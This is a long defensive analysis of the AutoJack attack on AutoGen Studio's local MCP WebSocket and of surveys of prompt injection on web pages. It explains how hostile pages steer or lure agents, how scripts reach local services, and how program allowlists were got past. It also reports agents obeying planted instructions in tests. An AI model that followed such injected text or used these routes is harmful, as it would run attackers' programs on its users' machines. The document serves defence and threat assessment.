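Coverage of hostile web pages has had similar problems. In April, AI News (2026) reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Those researchers had found hostile text on web pages, most of it unsophisticated, but reported no hijacked companies.

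### Hostile text on public web pages

Google searched several monthly copies of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most matches came from articles that explained prompt injection, so the phrase search alone would have been misleading.

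Much of the rest was pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests for AI agents to stay away. Google also found a few attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands that would delete a user's files. It thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't publish the page counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 pages or from 10,000 to 13,200.

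*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After checking the matches, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The earlier illustration of one page in 1,000 was therefore far too high for the web as a whole, though the rate may be higher on the pages that agents visit.

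The researchers added results from two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their apparent purposes. Some injections had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
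| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of the text in the web archive. Many apparently wanted to keep automated visitors from copying their content. Attempts to extract secrets, which would worry a company most, made up less than 0.1% of the total.

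Another 157 injections, about 1%, tried to make an AI system run a harmful command, but the researchers did not observe any of them working on anyone's system. In a laboratory test with 100 of the collected texts, models asked to summarise the pages followed the hostile instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs.

The texts most relevant to AutoJack are those that send an agent to another address. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that served as traps for AI visitors, for instance by telling an agent to contact an outside server, which would reveal it. Google describes a site with text meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading. The owners of these sites seem to have wanted to identify bots or waste their time, but an attacker could use the same method to send an agent to a page with a hostile script.

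However, neither survey could rule out AutoJack pages. Both began by searching for known phrases, but an AutoJack page needs only a script, not text addressed to an AI system. If an attacker got a user to submit the page's address, as in Microsoft's demonstration, there would be nothing for either survey to find.

### From planted text to real campaigns

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded from its own detections in March 2026 that attackers were "actively" using prompt injection in attacks. It described 12 cases, including one page designed to make an agent send the attacker $5,000 and another designed to make it buy running shoes.

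Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections. This is much higher than the 1% of harmful commands that Khodayari and colleagues found, but the two teams collected and classified their examples differently. Unit 42 rated severity by the apparent intent behind the text. One "critical" case was a hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database, which would do nothing to an agent that ignored the instruction or had no database.

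Unit 42's most elaborate example was a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. But Unit 42 said it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad-checking system in use.

In April, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found ten more injections on live websites, some aimed at fraud or stealing access keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani as saying that a browser AI "that can only summarize is low-risk". That is reasonable for planted text, since such an agent has few powers to misuse, but it doesn't hold for AutoJack, because the agent in that demonstration only summarised pages.

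Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered the Google and Forcepoint findings and described the web as "slowly but surely" filling with traps. "Slowly" seems right, because injections were rare in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues.

The clearest evidence of organised criminal interest came in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler found two campaigns that hid instructions for AI agents in web pages. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

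The attackers had pushed their sites up the search rankings to make agents more likely to find them. An AutoJack attacker could do the same. An agent researching a topic might then open the hostile page from ordinary search results, without a planted link or any instruction to go there.

### Confirmed exploitation of AI tools

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used. Risk Based Prioritization, a guide to ranking software flaws, explains that to list a flaw, CISA requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Security research and proofs of concept don't count, so Microsoft's demonstration would not qualify. Neither would Tenet Security's agentjacking tests, in which researchers got more than 100 agents to act on false error reports.

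SecurityWeek reports that CISA counts attempts that fail because the target isn't vulnerable or is a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. CISA doesn't count merely scanning for vulnerable systems. An entry in its catalogue is therefore good evidence that attackers have tried to use a flaw, but not necessarily that they have harmed anyone. AutoJack's absence from the catalogue would be little evidence that nobody has tried it, because the catalogue identifies flaws by CVE number and AutoJack appears to have none.

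SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* reports that a honeypot belonging to the security company Sysdig recorded a scanner probing the vulnerable part of PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the flaw became public. It says the flaw was "exploited in under four hours", but by CISA's standard the probe would count as exploitation only if whoever ran the scanner had also tried to use the flaw. The probe does show how little time users may have to install a fix.

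SecureW2 also says that attackers were already using a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's tool for building agents, when Microsoft disclosed it. The flaw let attackers gain extra privileges in Microsoft's agent service, but SecureW2 doesn't mention a hostile page or a localhost connection. SecureW2 sells identity products, names no victims and uses the case to argue for stronger identity checks, so its account is fairly weak evidence.

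A better-documented case from October 2026 involved a different kind of hijacking. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that took over exposed AI models and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) credits Symantec researchers with the discovery and says the agent was built to carry out an entire attack without human help.

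In that case the attackers used their own agent with the victims' models, whereas in AutoJack the victim's own agent opens the attacker's page. The October attacks show only that criminals now attack AI systems for profit, not that AutoJack has come into use, though a reader could easily think so from the words "AI Agent Hijacking" in Poireault's headline.

### The OECD's entry on ClawJacked

One public record claims that ClawJacked, a method close to AutoJack, has been used in real attacks. The record comes from a monitor of reported AI harms run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The summary in *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* describes ClawJacked as "exploited in the wild" and says that the harm was "realized, not just potential" and that malware campaigns had used the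 flaw.

A language model wrote both the summary and the explanation for classifying the case as an incident, and the OECD labels them as such. The OECD warns readers not to report the information as its official view. No specific victim, campaign or date appears in the text.

The account from Oasis Security, which found ClawJacked, doesn't support the claim. Oasis tested the attack in its own laboratory, and The Hacker News (2026) described a flaw that, if exploited, "could have allowed" a malicious site to take control. According to the news coverage, Oasis's report mentions no victim.

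News stories may have contributed to the mistake. The headline of Paganini (2026), *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, refers to a risk, but a hurried reader, or a model summarising many articles, could take it to mean that data had been stolen. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking* wrongly calls the attack indirect prompt injection. In ClawJacked, a script guessed the user's password, and no language model had to obey planted text.

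WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a March advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, says the centre had received no reports of exploitation on the government's networks. This is limited evidence, because it covers only one government in the first weeks after the disclosure. The advisory's list of CVE numbers also leaves out ClawJacked's, so it isn't entirely clear which flaw the statement concerns.

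The OECD's entry gives no reason to believe that anyone has used ClawJacked, though someone may have. A researcher who counted the entry as a confirmed attack would be relying on a machine-written sentence with no evidence behind it.

### What would confirm an AutoJack-style attack

To confirm an attack, an investigator would need to show that an agent's browser opened a hostile page, that the page's script connected to a powerful service on the same computer, and that the service then started a program the owner hadn't authorised. The investigator would also need to show that the person behind the page was an attacker, not a researcher testing with permission.

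Evidence of an attack would have to come from several places. The agent's history could show the visit, and a saved copy of the page could show the script. The computer's records could show AutoGen Studio, or a similar tool, starting the program moments later. A record of the WebSocket request would connect the visit to the program's launch. If that record included the origin label, it would also help establish how a page from the public internet could pass AutoGen Studio's check.

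Without the agent's history, an investigator might mistake another kind of attack for AutoJack, because both could leave the same malicious program on the computer. If the developer had opened the page in an ordinary browser, the attack would be more like ClawJacked. If the model had read hostile text and run a command itself, the attack would be prompt injection.

Researchers could look for attacks themselves by running a vulnerable copy of AutoGen Studio on an isolated machine, having a browsing agent visit large numbers of suspicious pages, and recording every attempt to reach the MCP WebSocket. Even a failed attempt to start a program there would count as exploitation under CISA's rules. If millions of visits produced no attempts, that would be much stronger evidence that attackers aren't using the method than the present lack of reports.

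## Which defences would break the attack, and what they leave open

AutoJack works only if several steps succeed in a row, so developers can protect themselves without waiting for a confirmed attack. The agent has to open a hostile page, the page's script has to reach AutoGen Studio, and AutoGen Studio has to accept the connection and start the program. Microsoft gives advice on each step but reports no tests of it. The case for these defences therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how the attack works and some lessons from similar flaws in other tools.

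The table shows the expected effect of each defence used on its own. The second column is for a browsing agent like the one in Microsoft's demonstration. The third is for an agent that runs its own code with fewer permissions than AutoGen Studio has, because with equal permissions an attacker who controlled that code would gain little by attacking AutoGen Studio. All the entries are deductions, not test results.

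| Defence | Script in an agent's browser | Agent that runs its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of websites | Stops pages on unlisted sites | Helps unless hostile text arrives another way |
| Filter for injected text | Helps only if planted text steers the agent | May catch the hostile instructions |
| Browser permission check | Probably stops it | No effect |
| Firewall against outside traffic | No effect | No effect |
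| Login on the local service | Stops it | Stops it unless the agent can find the password or token |
| Allowlist of programs | Limits what can start | Limits what can start |
| Separate machines or isolated containers | Stops it | Stops it |
| Detection of unexpected programs | Acts after the program starts | Acts after the program starts |

### Limiting where the agent browses

A developer could give the agent an allowlist of websites. A summariser limited to a company's own documentation would not have opened Microsoft's test page, so the attack would have failed. An allowlist is a poor fit for a general research agent, whose users want it to read pages that nobody listed in advance. An attacker who got a script onto a permitted site would also get past the list.

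Blocking known malicious sites is more convenient but weaker, since a new site won't be on the blocklist yet. Microsoft offers this through Defender's Network Protection feature, but notes that it works only if the agent's browser sends its traffic through the part of Windows that the feature inspects.

A better rule against AutoJack would let the agent's browser visit any public site but block addresses on the computer it runs on. A tool that summarises public pages would lose almost nothing. The rule has to cover every request a page makes, not just the address the user typed in.

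Playwright Capture, a tool that opens web pages and saves what it finds, shows how such restrictions can fail. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-687h-xw6f-q2qw*, a hostile page could redirect the tool's browser to local files or to services on the same computer, and the contents could leak through screenshots or saved pages. The developers have since patched the flaw. Neither this case nor the gaps in OpenClaw's address rules show how often such restrictions fail.

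### Filtering injected text

A prompt injection filter checks text for hostile instructions before the model acts on it. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, would probably not have stopped the attack in the company's demonstration, because the user supplied the address and the test page contained little besides a script.

Microsoft acknowledges that the filter may catch attempts to steer the agent but miss the script. The filter inspects the model's input, and the script doesn't have to be part of that input.

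Even an excellent filter for planted text would not stop agents from reaching hostile pages in other ways. Nobody has measured how agents would reach AutoJack pages, but suppose planted text caused half of the visits and the filter caught 90% of that text. The filter would then prevent 45% of the visits (0.5 × 0.9). The rest would come from bad addresses that users submitted, search results and planted text that the filter missed.

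Filtering still has the most measured evidence of any defence. In Anthropic's browser tests, screening both the agent's input and its actions cut successful injections from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. Those tests used Anthropic's own safeguards and measured whether the agent obeyed hostile text, not whether it opened a page. Microsoft gives no detection rate for Prompt Shields.

The drawbacks for a developer are some delay and the occasional false alarm, for example on an article that quotes an injection to explain it. Microsoft also suggests testing an agent before it browses the open web, and its testing tool PyRIT is open source. Such testing would show how easily planted text misleads a particular agent, but it would not test AutoGen Studio's login.

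In its May post on Semantic Kernel, Microsoft wrote that AI models "aren't security boundaries" and told developers to treat any tool input that a model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. Filters seem to call for the same caution. They let fewer attempts through, but another defence has to make the remaining ones harmless.

### Permission checks in browsers

Browser makers have been closing the route from public web pages to local services for reasons that have little to do with AI. Under an earlier plan, Private Network Access, the browser checked whether the local device accepted requests from outside. Its replacement, Local Network Access, prompts the user for permission instead, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). Chrome 142 introduced the prompt for ordinary web requests.

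Google did not extend the check to WebSockets until Chrome 147, which began to reach users in April 2026. Chrome for Developers (2025) had listed them among the connections that the first test version did not cover. The last of three approvals for the change was posted on the Chromestatus discussion thread on 18 March, a week after AutoGen's maintainers repaired their code. Chrome therefore let a public page open a WebSocket to localhost by default, without asking for permission, during the entire period when AutoGen's main branch was vulnerable.

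The new check would probably have stopped AutoJack. It depends on the network address a page came from and the address it is trying to reach, so a page from the public internet needs permission to contact localhost even if AutoGen Studio would have accepted its origin label. According to MDN, such requests fail outright if the page was loaded without a secure connection. The test page in Microsoft's write-up has an unencrypted address, so a browser with the check should have refused the connection without a prompt. A real attacker could easily set up encryption, but would still need permission to connect.

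The check applies only when a page contacts a more private kind of address than its own. A stranger's page on the public internet would trigger it when contacting localhost. But the origin in Microsoft's demonstration is unexplained, and if the researchers served their test page from localhost, the browser would not ask for permission and the demonstration might still work in a current browser.

The check's behaviour in a browser with no window matters more here than its behaviour for people. In *Handle Chrome's Local Network Access permission prompt*, a user called sam-yh complained to the developers of the testing tool TestCafe that the prompt blocked automated tests until something handled it, even in windowless mode. People running tests with Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling a browser from a program, found that Chrome treated an unanswered prompt as a refusal. Although inconvenient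 for testers, this is the right behaviour for a browsing agent. An agent's browser may even be safer than a person's in this respect, because nobody is there to click "allow".

Testers can avoid the problem by granting the permission in advance. A developer who copied that setting into an agent would remove the protection, quite possibly without realising it.

AutoGen's browsing agent uses Playwright, so the Chromium version that comes with Playwright also matters. Playwright's *Release notes* list Chromium 145 for version 1.58 and Chromium 147 for version 1.59, and the newest version, 1.65, comes with Chromium 158. A developer with a current copy should therefore have the check, while an agent set up in 2025 and never updated would still have a browser without it. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have published a test of AutoJack against a newer browser.

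Other browsers are at different stages:

- Firefox has asked for permission before such WebSocket connections since version 154, CyberInsider reports. Desktop users already had the check for other requests by default from version 153.
- Safari's engine, WebKit, was still getting the basic check in July 2026, when Gower (2026), in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, proposed code for it. Safari did already block the connections from secure pages that Luz tried in the ClawJacked research.
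- Applications that embed the engine of Microsoft's Edge browser had the check switched off by default in versions 145 and 146, according to Microsoft's *Local Network Access (LNA) in WebView2*. The equivalent component on Android doesn't support the WebSocket check.

For human users, the weak point is the permission prompt. In the master's thesis *Local Network Access Standard* (2026), van Ieperen crawled 45,000 websites and found many that contacted local devices, mostly because of bot detection scripts, developers' mistakes or attempts to reach a program on the user's computer. If harmless sites keep triggering the prompt, users may get into the habit of accepting it.

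None of this helps with an agent that runs its own code, since that code can connect to localhost without a browser.

### Why a firewall doesn't help

Microsoft tells users of AutoGen Studio to make it listen only on localhost and to add a firewall rule blocking all traffic from other computers to its port. These measures would not stop AutoJack, but they do protect against direct connections from other computers. For example, a firewall would have protected the copies of MCP Inspector that Oligo Security found anyone on the internet could reach.

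The rule would have done nothing against AutoJack. The agent requests the hostile page as ordinary web traffic, and the connection to AutoGen Studio then starts and ends on the same computer. The rule allows these connections because the developer's own browser uses them to display AutoGen Studio. A developer who followed only this part of Microsoft's list could easily feel protected without being any less exposed to the attack.

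### A login on every local service

Whatever the explanation for the origin label, a working login on the MCP WebSocket would have stopped Microsoft's demonstration, because the hostile script would not have had the secret needed to log in.

A login's strength depends heavily on the kind of secret it uses. OpenClaw had a password, and Oasis Security's script tried more than 300 guesses a second against it. At that speed, a script could try every six-digit code in under an hour, but trying all of the about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of a random 128-bit token would take more than 10²⁸ years. Anthropic chose a random token when it repaired MCP Inspector. ClawJacked and the Inspector repair are the best available evidence on logins, though they are case histories, not measurements.

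The service should also require the secret in the request itself rather than rely on a saved login, which browsers can attach to a connection automatically. Cross-site WebSocket hijacking traditionally exploits this behaviour. An agent's browser normally starts without the developer's saved logins, but some developers let an agent use their everyday browser so it can reach their accounts.

Microsoft recommends putting AutoGen Studio behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request first and checks the login before passing it on. The proxy should cover all paths, including any developers add later. If AutoGen Studio's own login check had covered every path, there would have been no MCP exemption to exploit.

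A proxy protects only the traffic that goes through it, a limit Microsoft doesn't mention. If AutoGen Studio keeps listening on its usual port, a script on the same machine can skip the proxy and connect directly. To prevent this, the developer would have to put AutoGen Studio somewhere the agent's browser can't reach, such as an isolated container, which would then provide much of the protection.

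A login barely inconveniences the developer, because the tool can generate a token when it starts and pass it to its own interface. But an agent that can read the developer's files might find the token, so a login works best when the agent runs under a separate account.

### What the MCP specification requires

The current MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026, 40 days after Microsoft's post. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) still requires the origin check and still advises that local servers listen only on localhost. It also says servers "should" have proper authentication for all connections.

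The Model Context Protocol specification says that servers "should" require a login. In technical standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, unlike "must", so a local server with no login can still comply. The June 2025 version had the same wording, about a month before the vulnerable WebSocket probably entered AutoGen Studio.

The specification gives DNS rebinding as the reason for the rules. A hostile site changes the address behind its own name to a local one, and the browser still treats it as the same site. An origin check works well against this because the label still carries the hostile site's name. It protects much less against a program that writes its own label. The specification also requires a server to refuse a label that is "present and invalid", but doesn't settle what to do with a request that has none.

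Compatibility with older software isn't a very good reason to leave logins optional here. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in advance that the July release would contain breaking changes, so developers had to revise their servers anyway. A stricter rule for local servers that can start programs would have been one more change among many. But plenty of MCP servers only look up the weather or search public documents, and a compulsory login would add little to those.

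These rules don't cover WebSockets. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) records that the official MCP toolkit for Python nevertheless included code for a WebSocket server, which accepted connections without checking origins. The toolkit's other connection methods had a setting for checking them, but it didn't apply to the WebSocket code. The developers had marked that code as deprecated, or no longer recommended for use. AutoGen Studio's flaw was different, because it did check origins, but in both cases a developer who chose a WebSocket got less protection than the standard route offered.

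The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), also begins its list of threats with improper authentication and missing access control, then covers failures to check input. AutoGen Studio's MCP WebSocket had all of these problems. A list of threats can help developers decide what to check, but it isn't evidence that any particular remedy works.

### Allowing only listed programs

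An allowlist of programs restricts what an intruder can do after getting in, but it does not prevent the break-in. In Microsoft's demonstration, it would have kept the calculator from starting.

Many local MCP servers start through a general-purpose program such as Python, which can run almost anything, so an allowlist that names only Python restricts very little. OX Security got past the allowlists in Upsonic and Flowise because permitted programs could start others. A stronger allowlist fixes the whole command, including its options, so the request can't change any of it.

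Blocklists are even weaker. Microsoft's researchers got around Semantic Kernel's blocklist of dangerous terms, and the fix relies mainly on allowlists, with a blocklist as an extra layer.

This is probably the most annoying defence for developers, who use AutoGen Studio to try out tools and would have to edit the list for every new one. Showing the full command and requiring approval is a reasonable compromise, as long as the approval comes through AutoGen Studio's own interface and a page's script can't supply it.

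### Separate containers, machines and accounts

A container normally has its own localhost. If the agent's browser runs inside one, a script that connects to localhost reaches the container, where AutoGen Studio isn't running. This would have stopped the demonstration, as would running the agent on another computer.

Putting AutoGen Studio in a container doesn't stop the attack if the agent's browser stays outside. The developer still needs to open AutoGen Studio in a browser, so the container has to make its port available on the computer's localhost, where the hostile script can also reach it. The program that the attack starts runs inside the container, where it can do less harm. The result is similar if AutoGen Studio and the agent's browser share a container. The Hacker News advises putting them in separate containers or virtual machines and also giving AutoGen Studio a low-privilege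 account, which would block the connection and limit any damage.

Microsoft lists a different user account, a container and a virtual machine as ways to separate the agent from the developer. They differ in how well they protect against AutoJack. All the accounts on a computer normally share one localhost, so an agent under a separate account can still reach AutoGen Studio. AutoGen Studio then starts the attack's program, which runs with AutoGen Studio's permissions, however few the agent has. A separate account therefore helps only if AutoGen Studio runs under it.

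The same objection applies to Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a product that gives agents their own identities in a company's systems. Microsoft says the product limits the damage from attacks "such as AutoJack" by ensuring that agents don't inherit a developer's privileges. That could well help when an agent misuses its own access. But in the demonstration, the privileges belonged to AutoGen Studio, so giving the agent its own identity would not have changed them.

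Isolation can also fail when developers leave openings in it. A container that shares the host's network can reach services on the host's localhost. In Semantic Kernel, a function for copying files out of a sandbox let a misled model write to the host computer. Microsoft found that the matching upload function could copy sensitive files, such as access keys, from the host into the sandbox.

Containers take time and some skill to set up, and moving files in and out of them is tedious. For quick experiments, Microsoft suggests Windows Sandbox, a temporary copy of Windows that discards everything when the user closes it. This limits how long an intruder can stay, but a program running inside could still send out any access keys the developer had put there. Microsoft also suggests Dev Box, its cloud-hosted workstation. If the agent and AutoGen Studio both ran on the same Dev Box, AutoJack would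 still work there, but the developer's personal laptop would be out of reach.

No one has published tests of any of these arrangements against AutoJack. The case for separate machines is still very strong, because the script needs a service on its own localhost, and with separate machines that service isn't there.

### Detecting unexpected programs

Endpoint detection software records which program started which, and can raise an alarm or stop a program when that sequence looks suspicious. Microsoft calls Defender "a high-leverage control" for AutoJack because the attack ends with a Python or Node process starting an unexpected program.

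"Unexpected" is hard to define because AutoGen Studio starts programs as part of its normal work. A strict rule would constantly interrupt developers, and a lenient one would miss an attacker who used an ordinary tool. Microsoft publishes neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for AutoJack. The first of its log searches would have missed the calculator opened in its own demonstration.

Detection also comes late, and a program may need only a second or two to copy an access key and send it away. But the same software covers many other attacks, so a company that already has it pays nothing extra. If the software finds something, Microsoft advises replacing the passwords and keys on the machine and checking whether the intruder set any program to start automatically.

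Knowing where AutoGen Studio is installed would help a company decide what to watch. Microsoft's software inventory is meant to show where software is installed, but Microsoft warns that Python packages might not appear in it.

### Microsoft's products and its free advice

Microsoft's post recommends more than a dozen of its own products and features, from Prompt Shields to Security Copilot, and gives no test results for any of them. Some would act on the attack directly, but others, such as the tools that control access to a company's cloud accounts, would matter only after an attacker had taken over the developer's computer and tried to go further. A reader could conclude that defending against AutoJack requires a large security budget.

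The measures most likely to stop the attack are free: running the agent and AutoGen Studio on separate machines or in isolated containers, updating AutoGen Studio and the agent's browser, and requiring a login. Microsoft puts these measures ahead of its product list. The Hacker News reached much the same conclusions without recommending any products, but it was working from Microsoft's account, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

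### Strict defaults or convenience

AutoGen Studio's developers had good reasons to make it easy to start. Each extra step would put off some of the newcomers they hoped to reach, and they would learn nothing from a research tool that nobody used. Users may also switch off a security feature that irritates them.

Strict defences also break legitimate software. QZ, whose QZ Tray software lets web pages send jobs to local printers, warned customers that Chrome 147 would block its connections until users gave permission. Chrome's engineers estimated on the Chromestatus thread that about 0.1% of page loads opened a WebSocket to a local address. Chrome has so much traffic that even this small share represents many people. The engineers postponed the restriction several times while they worked with the affected developers.

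One compromise is to add the protection but leave it off by default. The developers of MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects AI agents to databases, did this in version 0.25.0. According to *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, users could now restrict which hosts and origins the server accepted, but both settings accepted everything by default to avoid breaking existing setups. The server printed a warning when it started. The entry still rates the flaw as critical.

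Warnings are a poor substitute for a safe default here, because users would have to foresee an attack that the developers did not. Calling the software a prototype doesn't limit what an attacker could reach either, because people try out prototypes on the same laptops that hold their real passwords and keys.

Convenience is a much better reason to leave out some defences than others. A strict allowlist of programs would interfere with AutoGen Studio's purpose, and its developers could reasonably leave that to the user. An automatic token would require almost no effort from users, and Anthropic had already added one to MCP Inspector, another tool for developers trying things out. AutoGen Studio could do the same and still start with a single command.
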